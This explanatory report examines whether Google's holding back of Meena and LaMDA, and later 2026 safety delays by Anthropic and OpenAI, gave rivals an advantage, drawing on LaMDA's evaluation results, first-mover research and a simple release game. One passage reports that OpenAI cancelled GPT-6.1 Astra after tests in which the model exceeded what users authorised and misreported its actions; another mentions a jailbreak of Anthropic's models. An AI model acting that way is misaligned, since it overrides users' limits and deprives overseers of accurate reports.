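# Does delaying a chatbot for safety give competitors an advantage? Google's LaMDA and later decisions

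## What it means to hold back a chatbot, and what a rival might gain

In 2022 Google had a working chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), but kept it from the public apart from a constrained demonstration. At the end of November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became hugely popular within days. Two weeks later Google employees asked at a company meeting whether this was a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small startup, according to the CNBC report on which Slashdot based *Google execs warn company's reputation could suffer if it moves too fast*. People have argued ever since about whether Google lost its lead by being cautious. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said in December 2025 that the company "for sure messed up", as Search Engine Land reported in *Sergey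 Brin*. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, maintains that the product was not good enough to release. The Free Press Journal presented this as strategy rather than failure in *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). In 2026 OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also held back models on safety grounds, which added new cases to the dispute.

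### From pretraining to general availability

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to follow, using numerical settings called weights that are adjusted during training. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the developer has the program predict passage after passage from a very large body of text and corrects the weights after each error. The model can then continue almost any document, but it is poor at conversation. The developer therefore trains it further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and training shifts the weights towards the answers they prefer. A chatbot is the resulting model with an interface where a person types a message and gets a reply.

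A company's chatbot can be more or less ready for release. Pichai said on the Cheeky Pint podcast in April 2026 that in 2022 Google had no version of LaMDA that had gone through RLHF end to end, and that the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" than the company could accept.

Internal use comes next. Staff test the model, some of them by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and may also use it in the company's own projects. Restricted access follows, in which the developer offers the model only to selected partners or testers. At general availability, any customer or member of the public can use it. Some developers use a staged release, deliberately moving through these steps slowly to leave time between them to watch for harm. The order is not strict. Google already had technology from the LaMDA project working inside its search engine while it withheld the chatbot, according to The Independent's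 *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it after general availability. This isn't possible with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and nobody can recall the copies.

### Four decisions that go by the same name

Strictly speaking, a developer delays a release when it has a model it could offer to the public and postpones doing so. Journalists also use "delay" and "pause" for three other decisions.

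A developer can hold back a chatbot by postponing its training or its release. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. The delay gave staff at least six more weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values). In the same essay, Amodei said Anthropic had also delayed some releases because its safeguards against misuse were too weak, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

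Claude Mythos is an example of restricted access. Anthropic announced a preview for a limited set of users in April 2026, and in June it released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, to everyone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The two versions share one underlying model (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*), but Fable 5 passes some requests, including some harmless ones, to an older model.

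In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled outright the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the decision followed tests in which the model exceeded what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. However, OpenAI kept refining the underlying model, and the work may feed into later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

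Readers of the headlines could easily have missed these differences. Anthropic had postponed training, but Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), published in Fortune, referred to a paused release in its title. The summary at the head of Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) likewise described a release put off by six weeks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* correctly referred to training, and Scripps News's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported the training and release decisions separately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* used "pauses" for a launch that OpenAI had scrapped. OpenAI did pause training, evaluation and some uses of its most capable models that month, but because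 of an incident with a different model.

Each of these decisions helps a rival in a different way. A firm that postpones training has no new model, and competitors who keep training gain on it for as long as it waits. A firm that withholds a finished model loses sales but can still use the model internally, including for research on the next one. Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for such research would delay this internal benefit. Restricted access can bring in some revenue and some experience of how outsiders use the system. A firm that cancels a launch has to sell its older model for longer, but it keeps what its researchers learned.

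### Why a developer might wait

Developers most readily cite the risk of harm as their reason for holding back a chatbot. A chatbot may harm users by giving them abusive replies or bad advice. It may also harm people who never use it, since a model that is good at finding software flaws can help an attacker break into a hospital's or a bank's systems.

Reputational risk is the loss a firm expects if its product's errors or offensive output damage trust in the firm. It overlaps with harm but grows with the firm's reputation, so Google loses more than a startup does from the same wrong answer. Gaurav Nemade, the first product manager of LaMDA, told TheWrap for *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* that Google thinks hard about such damage and tends to be conservative. Noam Shazeer, who worked at Google before he founded the chatbot company Character.AI, told Business Insider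 (2023) that Google did not believe a chatbot would win enough users to justify any risk to its name.

A developer may also hold back a chatbot because of legal risk, which includes government orders as well as lawsuits. In *AI #173*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounted how the White House shut down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by imposing export controls. Officials cited a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic did not choose that withdrawal, but a developer that expects such an order has reason to wait until its safeguards are stronger.

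A firm may also have two reasons to hold back a chatbot that are unrelated to safety. One is the cost of running it, since every reply uses computing time. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, estimated that an exchange with a language model likely cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put ChatGPT's cost at a couple of cents or more per conversation. The Japan Times (2023) reported both figures. The other reason is the threat to an existing product. Google earns money when people click on advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves less room for them. Fortune (2023) put Google's share of the search market at 93% and that of Microsoft's Bing at under 3%, so Google could hardly gain share and might lose some, which made chatbots a greater risk for Google than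 for Microsoft.

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these motives decided a case, because several of them usually lead to the same decision. A confident false answer from LaMDA would have misled the user, embarrassed Google and weakened trust in its search engine. The executives' own accounts don't settle the question. In December 2022 Pichai and Dean spoke of reputation. In February 2023 Hennessy said the product was not ready, as *Google was hesitant* (D'Cruze, 2023) reported, and later that month he gave the cost estimate, which would support a less flattering explanation. In 2025 Brin said Google had been too scared, because chatbots "say dumb things". In 2026 Pichai mentioned toxicity and a high quality bar inherited from search. He added that Google may have missed a signal, because progress between models was easier to see in computer code, where OpenAI had an early view through GitHub.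 These accounts are compatible, and none gives the advertising business as the main reason, but a company has obvious reasons to describe its caution as concern for the public.

The timing is somewhat more informative. Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, while Hennessy was still saying that the company hesitated to turn it into a product. The chatbot's quality had probably not changed much in the ten weeks since ChatGPT's release, but staying out of the market had become riskier. This fits Shazeer's description of a trade-off better than a fixed safety standard, though it doesn't show how much weight Google gave each risk before ChatGPT.

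Newer delays have drawn similar doubts. The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* that Anthropic's caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt", since a firm whose model outperforms its competitors' has little to lose by building anticipation. In June, the newsletter's *Behold Mythos!* called the split into a restricted and a public version reasonable, but noted that some observers still saw the emphasis on safety as an attempt to convince the market that Anthropic had the strongest technology.

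### What counts as an advantage

The claim that a delay "helped competitors" is incomplete unless it specifies what they gained. The most visible measure is users, which is where ChatGPT had its early lead. Revenue is a separate measure, because a popular free service can lose money on every conversation and because some developers depend little on consumers. Drew reports in *Anthropic's CEO Says He Doesn't Do 'Code Reds'* that Amodei made this last point at The New York Times's DealBook Summit, after Altman had declared a "code red" at OpenAI over Google's latest successes. Amodei suggested that Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and so need not worry about losing the public's favour whenever a competitor releases a model. The code red also shows that a lead can shrink, since OpenAI had once surprised Google and was now alarmed by Google's progress.

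A delay that drives away engineers who want to ship products may attract others who care about safety. Brin named Ilya Sutskever among the Google people who went to OpenAI to build what Google had not. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down.

Investors can reward caution. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, the shares rose roughly 7% at the market's opening on news of the postponed training. In February 2023, by contrast, Alphabet's hurried chatbot, Bard, made an error that helped erase $100 billion from the company's market value.

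Model lead is the time a rival needs to match a developer's best model. It is the measure most relevant to safety, since a developer with a long lead can wait without falling behind. A developer can lose its lead but keep most of the resources needed to regain it, as Google did. Pichai concedes that Google fell behind on frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of the time) but points out that it still had its research teams, its own chips and data centres, and products with enormous numbers of users.

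The last measure is influence over industry practice. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", which he describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as making AI companies compete on safety. If rivals copy only a commercial leader, then every delay that weakens Anthropic's market position also weakens its example. Mowshowitz disputes that premise in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that a company can set an example from second place and that Anthropic, by racing at the frontier, also induces others to race. If he is right, a developer can give up some of its lead without losing much of its influence. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, which implies that he thinks the strategy can survive such losses.

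### The release that nobody observed

The effect of a delay, on any of these measures, is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the firm released earlier. Nobody observes the second outcome (the counterfactual problem), and people who were close to LaMDA make incompatible claims about it. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer known for claiming that LaMDA was sentient, predicted in December 2022 that it "would smoke ChatGPT" if Google ever released it. Pichai says that Google could not possibly have put it out at that time. On his account, LaMDA barely meets the definition of a release delay, because Google had no finished product to withhold.

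Pichai said at a conference in 2025 that in "a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. On the podcast, he put the figure at about nine months. He did not say exactly when those months begin. If they run from ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI would still have launched first.

The answer also depends on which earlier decision we imagine Google changing. It could have released LaMDA in 2022 as it was, with its toxic replies. It could have paid for more RLHF and had a better chatbot sooner. Or it could have spent far more on computing power from 2017, when its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Only the first is purely a decision about release. Brin mixes them when he regrets both that Google underinvested after the transformer paper and that it was afraid to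 show chatbots to people. Altman's often-repeated remark that Google could have crushed OpenAI is about another choice, how seriously Google took its rival in 2023, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World recounts in *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025). So even firm evidence that Google lost ground would not show that caution about release was the cause.

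Anthropic's share price presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Shares rose 7% after the company announced the delay, but the same essay announced new legislative proposals, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption had circulated over the weekend. Investors may have been rewarding the caution, responding to the rumour, or reacting to something else.

The closest comparison to an earlier LaMDA release is Bard, a chatbot Google released while its makers still had doubts about it. Bard's costly error suggests that an earlier LaMDA would have embarrassed Google too. But Bard arrived when people were comparing it with ChatGPT and investors were watching for signs of weakness. They might have been more patient with a modest experiment in the summer of 2022.

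## Why Google did not release Meena and LaMDA

Some Google researchers had wanted a modest experiment well before the summer of 2022. Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began building a chatbot in the work time Google let employees spend on side projects. He was given few staff. Shazeer, who later joined him, told Business Insider that De Freitas recruited an "army" of colleagues who neglected their own jobs to help. Their chatbot, Meena, later became LaMDA.

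### Meena and the refused requests

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) first made Meena public in January 2020. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. To measure its quality, the researchers asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it would also fit many other remarks. Specificity matters because a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% on making sense. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, 23 points above the existing chatbots in the comparison and 7 points below people.

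This score does not measure harm. A crowdworker could mark down a reply that looked factually wrong, but a bigoted joke might get a full score if it suited the conversation. The published results therefore showed that Meena conversed better than other chatbots of its kind, but not whether it was fit for public use.

The fullest account of what followed is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Meena's team asked to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with its language model GPT-2. According to Nemade, the product manager, Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet its AI principles on safety and fairness. Pichai had announced Google's seven AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for identifying drone targets. One is that AI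 should be "built and tested for safety", which leaves executives to decide how much testing is enough.

Nemade worked on the chatbot until 2020, so he is a good witness to this refusal. Google's spokesman was vaguer, saying that the chatbot had gone through many reviews over the years and that the company had barred wider releases "for various reasons". Some employees also had in mind Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into praising Hitler.

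Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, then joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. Shazeer and De Freitas asked Google to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, to put it into the voice helper Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and later to offer a public demo. The Assistant team ran experiments in which LaMDA answered users' questions, but executives would not allow a public demo. The Journal's sources say executives cited safety and fairness in at least one of these refusals, but what they said in the others is not known.

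Google was also in a public dispute over this technology. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, said Google had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and for complaining about it. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. In May 2021 the company promised to double its AI ethics group. A week later Pichai showed LaMDA at Google's annual conference, but only in two prerecorded conversations, answering questions as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. In one of the few statements of Google's reasoning from before ChatGPT, two Google vice presidents wrote at the time that minimising the risks of such technologies was their "highest priority".

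Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay, without promising them a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI.

### How Google measured LaMDA

Both men were still listed as authors when Google published its paper on the chatbot in January 2022. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) described a model with up to 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, trained on 1.56 trillion words of text. Pretraining the largest version took slightly more computation than GPT-3 had, so Google was not behind OpenAI in scale.

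The researchers scored LaMDA on quality, safety and groundedness. For quality, they kept Meena's two questions and added a third about whether a reply was interesting, meaning likely to catch someone's attention, or witty, unexpected or insightful. Five crowdworkers rated each reply, and at least three had to say yes for it to meet a criterion.

The researchers based the safety score on a list of objectives derived from Google's AI principles, such as avoiding risks of harm and unfair bias. This made the standard that leaders had used against Meena measurable. A reply counted as safe if, for every objective, at least two of three crowdworkers found no violation. The test used 1,458 conversational turns, held back from a collection in which people had tried to provoke bad replies.

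Groundedness applies only to replies that make claims about the outside world:

groundedness = replies whose claims an authoritative source supports ÷ all replies that make such claims

A reply such as "That's a great idea" therefore does not affect the groundedness score. Groundedness also differs from truth, because a source can be wrong and some true statements have no source.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA for quality and 8,000 for safety, and other crowdworkers rated the replies. The model learned from these ratings to predict how people would judge a reply. For each user message, LaMDA generated several candidate replies and discarded those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), where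 P is the predicted probability that crowdworkers would give the reply that label, and sent the highest-scoring one. The researchers also used these predictions to select 800,000 good turns from the pretraining conversations and trained the model to produce replies like them.

To improve LaMDA's groundedness, Google recorded crowdworkers looking up its claims and correcting its replies, then trained the model to imitate them using a search system, a calculator and a translator. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's draft reply included the claim that she had inspired the painter Miró, which was implausible because he had stopped working before her first solo exhibitions. Two searches found no support for the claim, and LaMDA replaced it in the final reply with the detail that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement, which a search result confirmed.

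Making the model larger improved its quality but did little for safety. This is unsurprising, since pretraining teaches a model to predict its source text, which included unsafe material. Fine-tuning improved every score. The final LaMDA's replies made sense 92.3% of the time. Of the replies with factual claims, 73.2% could be attributed to a known source, and LaMDA gave a citation in 65% of the cases that called for one.

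Thoppilan and colleagues also had crowdworkers write replies as a human baseline. LaMDA beat them on interestingness and came close on several other measures. On safety it remained "far from" their level, and on groundedness it was far behind crowdworkers who could use search tools. The researchers warn that this baseline may be weak, because the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write excellent replies. A weak baseline would make LaMDA's shortfall in safety more worrying.

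In one trial application, LaMDA played Mount Everest for educational purposes. Crowdworkers found 65% of its replies helpful, compared with 18% for the same model without fine-tuning, but about 30% of its replies contained facts they could not trace to a known source. In a second trial application, LaMDA recommended music and gave a broken link in about 7% of replies.

### Did the results support a decision to wait?

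"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" supported waiting before a general release. Thoppilan and colleagues described their work as a recipe for eventually making "production-ready versions for specific applications", not a finished product. They also said that their testers could find common problems but not rare ones. At Google's scale, rare problems can affect many people. If one reply in 10,000 were seriously offensive, a test of 1,458 replies would probably miss the problem. But if each of Google Assistant's 500 million monthly users received one reply a month, about 50,000 of them would see an offensive one.

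The same results give much less support to keeping LaMDA from outside researchers. If a company's own testers miss rare faults, an obvious remedy is to add more testers with different backgrounds, and the paper recommends broader, continuous testing and work with trusted partners. It also suggests that different uses may warrant different levels of safety. A small trial with warnings doesn't need to be as safe as a product for half a billion people.

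The results also don't suggest that the wait had to be long. The fine-tuning data amounted to less than 0.001% of the pretraining data and still produced large gains, and the researchers expected more data to bring further gains. They described collecting human judgements as slow and expensive, but Google could afford it. The paper shows how much LaMDA had improved and how far it still was from human performance, but not what score would have been good enough for release, so an executive could have cited it to justify either releasing LaMDA or holding it back.

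Google refused the Meena request and the early LaMDA requests before it published these results. Executives may have seen internal figures, and earlier versions were presumably worse, but the paper is better evidence about the choice Google faced in 2022 than about its refusals in 2020 and 2021.

### Lemoine, the AI Test Kitchen and the December meeting

In June 2022 the Google engineer Lemoine made public his claim that LaMDA was sentient and published conversations with it. Experts called the claim ridiculous, according to Fortune's *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’ is ridiculous* (2022). Google said his concerns lacked merit and fired him for violating its employment and data-security policies. That September Pichai told an audience that LaMDA was "not sentient by any stretch of the imagination", according to Robison's *Alphabet CEO Sundar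 Pichai says ‘broken’ Google Voice assistant proves that A.I. isn’t sentient* (2022).

Lemoine's claim matters here even if no one believed it, because Thoppilan and colleagues had warned five months earlier that people might attribute a personality to such systems, and one of Google's own engineers had now done so in public. Lemoine later told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but dropped the plan when his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. If so, Google came within weeks of a release half a year before ChatGPT. But this account rests on his word alone, and it gives him a large part in events.

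Pichai remembers the same conference differently. On the Cheeky Pint podcast, he said that Google launched the AI Test Kitchen there, an app for trying out LaMDA, and restricted it because LaMDA still lacked full RLHF. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that users got access in August and that the app limited them to structured scenarios instead of open conversation. The two accounts could both be true if Google withheld a freer version in May, but no one else has confirmed that such a version was ready.

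The app gave Google some experience with outside users of LaMDA at little risk. But Google could not learn from it whether people wanted an open-ended chatbot, because the app did not offer one. Another Google experiment drew discouraging reactions. The novelist Robin Sloan, who tried a writing tool built on the company's AI, told Fortune (2023) that such technology impresses at first and then disappoints in countless small ways.

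After ChatGPT's release, employees asked at a company meeting in December 2022 whether Google had missed an opportunity. Dean cited reputational risk, and he and Pichai said a chatbot's errors could damage people's trust in Google's other products, above all search. Dean also named bias, toxicity and safety as concerns and said that some rival models "make stuff up" when they are unsure. He said Google was "absolutely looking" to bring its language models into prominent products. The Independent pointed out that ChatGPT already had many of these problems and often gave confident answers that were badly wrong. Its popularity showed that users would forgive such faults in a startup's free experiment, but they might not forgive them in a company they relied on for facts.

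### The explanations compared

Participants have since offered at least five explanations, some of which overlap.

| Explanation | Who gave it, and when | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA was too toxic and unreliable | Google's spokesman, March 2023; Pichai, April 2026 | Safety and groundedness results in the LaMDA paper |
| Errors would damage trust in Google | Dean and Pichai, December 2022; Shazeer, 2023 | Tay; Google's preference for controlled demonstrations |
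| A chatbot would threaten search advertising | Current and former employees, March 2023 | Advertising's share of Alphabet's revenue |
| Replies cost too much | Hennessy, February 2023 | His estimate of ten times the cost of a keyword search |
| Too few people would want a chatbot | Shazeer, 2023 | OpenAI's own low-key launch of ChatGPT |

All the dates in the middle column fall after ChatGPT's release. Even Google's refusal to release Meena in 2020, which supports the first explanation, is known mainly from what Nemade said in 2023. By then everyone knew which choice had turned out better, and most of the speakers had something to defend. Pichai was explaining his own decision. Shazeer was running a chatbot company that he had founded because Google would not release his work. This doesn't make either account false, but the LaMDA paper deserves more weight than both on the state of the technology,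 because it listed the faults before ChatGPT's release, when no one yet needed them as an excuse.

Pichai's account partly agrees with the paper. LaMDA's fine-tuning used human ratings mainly to filter and rank replies, not for reinforcement learning. Pichai may therefore be right that Google had no version with full RLHF, but LaMDA did have some safety training. He did not say which version struck him as toxic, and the paper found a large difference between the model before and after fine-tuning. The Journal's sources described a different fault, saying that tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist.

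Concern for reputation best explains what Google allowed and refused, though worry about harm would have produced much the same pattern. Google refused an open public demo of LaMDA, which would almost certainly have produced an embarrassing reply, but showed the model in prerecorded conversations and structured scenarios, where that was unlikely. In an interview for Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Nemade said that OpenAI, unlike Google, mostly did not care about public relations and was willing to release a flawed product and improve it with its users.

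The advertising explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. The Journal reported that executives worried that public demonstrations could harm Google's reputation and its search-advertising business, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion of revenue in 2022. They may have feared that chatbots would replace searches, or only that a scandal would drive users away. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, said the company had also been testing AI-written answers in search internally since early 2022, which it would have had less reason to do if it were set on protecting the old format. Another commercial worry was that such answers would take traffic from news sites and other publishers, with whom Google already had long-running disputes.

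Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind, gives the most direct testimony that staff feared LaMDA would harm the search business. In ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, he recalled that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics", who said that LaMDA would never be safe, would always hallucinate (make up facts) and would undermine search. The other half thought it was the future of search. In his account, the same people raised both safety and commercial objections. However, he now runs Microsoft's AI division, which competes with Google. The article also says that he was still working at Google when ChatGPT launched, but that he had founded another company months earlier, so it is unclear how much of the final year he saw.

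Cost is the weakest explanation for the refusals. The Journal's account of them does not mention it, and Hennessy gave his cost estimate only after Google had announced Bard. Expense would have been a serious objection to putting LaMDA into Assistant for hundreds of millions of people, but it does not explain refusing access to a few outside researchers, whose use would have cost Google almost nothing. Concern about advertising does not explain that refusal either, since a small research trial would not have drawn people away from Google's search engine.

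It is easier to believe that Google doubted the demand for a chatbot, because OpenAI seems to have had the same doubt. Elad Gil, an investor who interviewed Pichai on the podcast with John Collison, had talked to people who worked on ChatGPT and recalled that it was "a little bit of a buried launch". Pichai agreed that its success had not been obvious beforehand. However, De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that chatbots would transform search. Executives had no large public trial by which to judge that prediction, and running one would have meant taking the risk they were trying to avoid.

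The sharpest disagreement is about what Google would have done without ChatGPT. Pichai says the company was "figuring out how to get it out", while Nemade is convinced that Google would not have released the technology if OpenAI had not forced it to. The AI Test Kitchen and the search experiments support Pichai's account. The earlier refusals support Nemade's, though he left the project in 2020 and could not observe the later plans directly. Google's explanation for Bard also partly supports Nemade's view. The company told the Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that because of the excitement about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

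## How one firm's delay can become another's gain

Google's haste over Bard suggests that its executives thought further delay would hurt the company once OpenAI was in the market. A first-mover advantage is a lasting benefit from entering a market before rivals. In *First Movers Advantages*, Montgomery and Lieberman (1988) traced it to three sources: a lead in technology, early control of scarce resources, and the money and effort customers must spend to switch to a later brand. All three exist for chatbots, though not all are strong.

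### What a rival gains while a developer waits

The most obvious gain is user habit. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) describes a theory that customers stay with the first brand that works for them because they can't be sure a later one will. People may also judge later brands against the early one. Both effects probably helped ChatGPT. But anyone can try a second chatbot by opening another website and typing the same question. Switching becomes hard only when a chatbot has stored a user's past work, or when a business has built software around it.

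Chatbots also lack the strongest form of customer lock-in, the network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. A person gains little directly when a neighbour uses the same chatbot. Network effects make it hard for even fast followers to displace a popular social media or gaming platform, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*.

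A firm that releases a chatbot may learn from the public's conversations with it. If a million people each had one conversation a day with the chatbot, the firm would collect as many conversations in about 20 minutes as Google's crowdworkers held to improve LaMDA. The public's conversations lack the crowdworkers' careful ratings, but they show what people want from a chatbot and how they try to get around its safeguards. Rivals can learn some of this too, by using the chatbot themselves and reading complaints about it.

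Delay can also drive staff away, as it did at Google when De Freitas and Shazeer left. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list research talent, data and hardware among the resources that an early firm can secure before they become scarce. A researcher who leaves in frustration takes away skill and knowledge of what the unreleased model can do. However, Golder and Tellis cite earlier work suggesting that a late entrant can hire more productive workers than the pioneer.

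A successful launch also attracts capital and attention. Investors learn more about demand from a popular product than from a private demonstration, and the company can spend their money on computing power. If only a few suppliers sell it, a long-term contract with one of them can shut out later entrants. This mattered less to Google, which already had the money and the hardware, than it would to a start-up that needs one launch to pay for its next model.

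Rivals also gain research time if the developer postpones training or keeps a new model from its own researchers. Suppose a new model made researchers 25% more productive (a hypothetical figure). If the firm kept it from them for four weeks, it would lose one week of ordinary work. With Anthropic's planned 14-day wait, it would lose three and a half days. Postponing training sets the firm back further, because it still has no new model to use when the delay ends.

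### What the waiting firm gains

Montgomery and Lieberman found that late entrants have advantages of their own. They can benefit from the pioneer's spending, wait until it is clearer what the technology can do and what customers want, and adopt a newer technology while the pioneer is slow to change. Askell and colleagues add that a late entrant may have a better idea of what regulators will require.

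Google learned much of this from ChatGPT. OpenAI took the risk of launching it, and the launch showed that people wanted an open-ended chatbot. If every developer had waited in 2022, none of them would have had this information, even with more internal testing.

An established firm can also keep its distribution and its customers' trust while it waits. Google could offer a chatbot to Google Assistant's existing users whenever it had one ready, while a start-up has to build its user base gradually. But this advantage lasts only while those users stay. A firm that waits for years and then rushes its launch can still damage the trust it was protecting, as Google did with Bard.

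### How earlier pioneers fared

Before 1993, most research suggested that pioneers did well, with market shares of about 30%. But the main databases covered only surviving firms, which reported for themselves when they had entered the market. In one database, 52% of firms counted themselves among the pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead read articles and books, where possible from when each market was new, to find out which firms had sold first. They measured how these pioneers did in 36 product categories, from cameras to personal computers.

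They also looked at early leaders, the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. For example, Chux pioneered disposable nappies in 1950, but Pampers entered in 1961 and came to lead the market.

| | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

A brand counted as a failure if its owner stopped selling it in that category. Failures had a market share of zero, and surviving pioneers averaged 19%. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years after in markets that began after the Second World War.

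One critic told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that the 47% failure rate was too high, because many start-ups disappear when their owners sell them at a profit. Golder and Tellis point out that they measured market share, not profit, and that a pioneer has the market to itself for a time. The comparison is also biased toward early leaders, because a firm had to succeed to count as one.

These results are often a poor guide to ChatGPT, which was not a pioneer in this sense because Microsoft had released Tay six years earlier. But ChatGPT was the leading product when the market took off, so OpenAI counts as an early leader, and more than half of early leaders kept their position. The research therefore suggests that Google lost little by failing to be first with Meena in 2020, but may have lost much more by letting another firm lead in 2022. Establishing what Google actually lost would require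 evidence from the chatbot market itself. Golder and Tellis attribute early leaders' success largely to their willingness to commit large resources, and Google had ample resources to commit.

Early leadership may also be worth less where technology changes quickly. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where vintage effects, the benefits later entrants get from newer technology, were strong. Pioneers also did worse where customers cared most about quality. Both conditions seem to hold for chatbots, since each better model gives users a reason to reconsider which one they use. UCLA Anderson Review describes a similar result for European mobile phone companies. Pioneers of one generation of networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the next generation arrived.

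Lieberman now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". He thinks giants should probably follow quickly once a pioneer has paid to create the market, while a small start-up has no good alternative to pioneering. Google and OpenAI did roughly this, whether or not Google planned it. But comparisons of pioneers with followers also have the counterfactual problem, as UCLA Anderson Review explains, so this doesn't settle whether following was Google's best option.

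### A release game with imaginary numbers

A simple game shows how the size of a first-mover advantage affects the decision to wait. Two firms each have a chatbot that needs more safety work. Each must release now or wait until the work is finished, without knowing what the other will do. Using invented numbers throughout, suppose the market is worth V = 100. If both firms release at the same time, now or later, they split it evenly. If only one releases early, it gets a share f = 0.7, or 70, and the other gets 30. Any firm that releases early also loses h through lawsuits, embarrassment and reduced trust in its other products.

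| A firm's payoff | If its rival waits | If its rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| It releases early | 70 − h | 50 − h |
| It waits | 50 | 30 |

Releasing early wins a firm 20 more of the market whatever its rival does. In general, this gain is (f − ½)V, so a firm does better by releasing early when h is below that amount, which here is 20.

Suppose h is 10 for both firms. Both release, and each gets 50 − 10 = 40. Each would get 50 if both waited, but neither can ensure this alone, because a firm that waits while its rival releases gets only 30. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

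Suppose the firms differ. An established company has h = 25 because a scandal would hurt its other products, while a start-up has h = 5. The established company waits and gets 30, since it would get only 25 by releasing. The start-up releases and gets 65, instead of the 50 it would get if both waited. This is the LaMDA pattern, and it can arise even if both firms care equally about safety. An observer might praise the established company for its responsibility, although it waited because it had more to lose from a scandal.

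The game also suggests why Google might have changed course. If ChatGPT's popularity had convinced executives that the market was worth 150, the threshold for release would have risen to 30, above the incumbent's h of 25. The executives' estimate of h may also have fallen once they saw how readily people forgave a chatbot's mistakes.

These results depend on f, and research on pioneers gives reasons to doubt that f is as high as 0.7. If f were 0.52, the threshold would be only 2 and even the start-up would wait. If later entrants did better than the first, f would be below one half, and no firm would want to go first even if early release did it no harm. Since a firm has to decide before it knows f, overestimating the first-mover advantage is enough to start a race.

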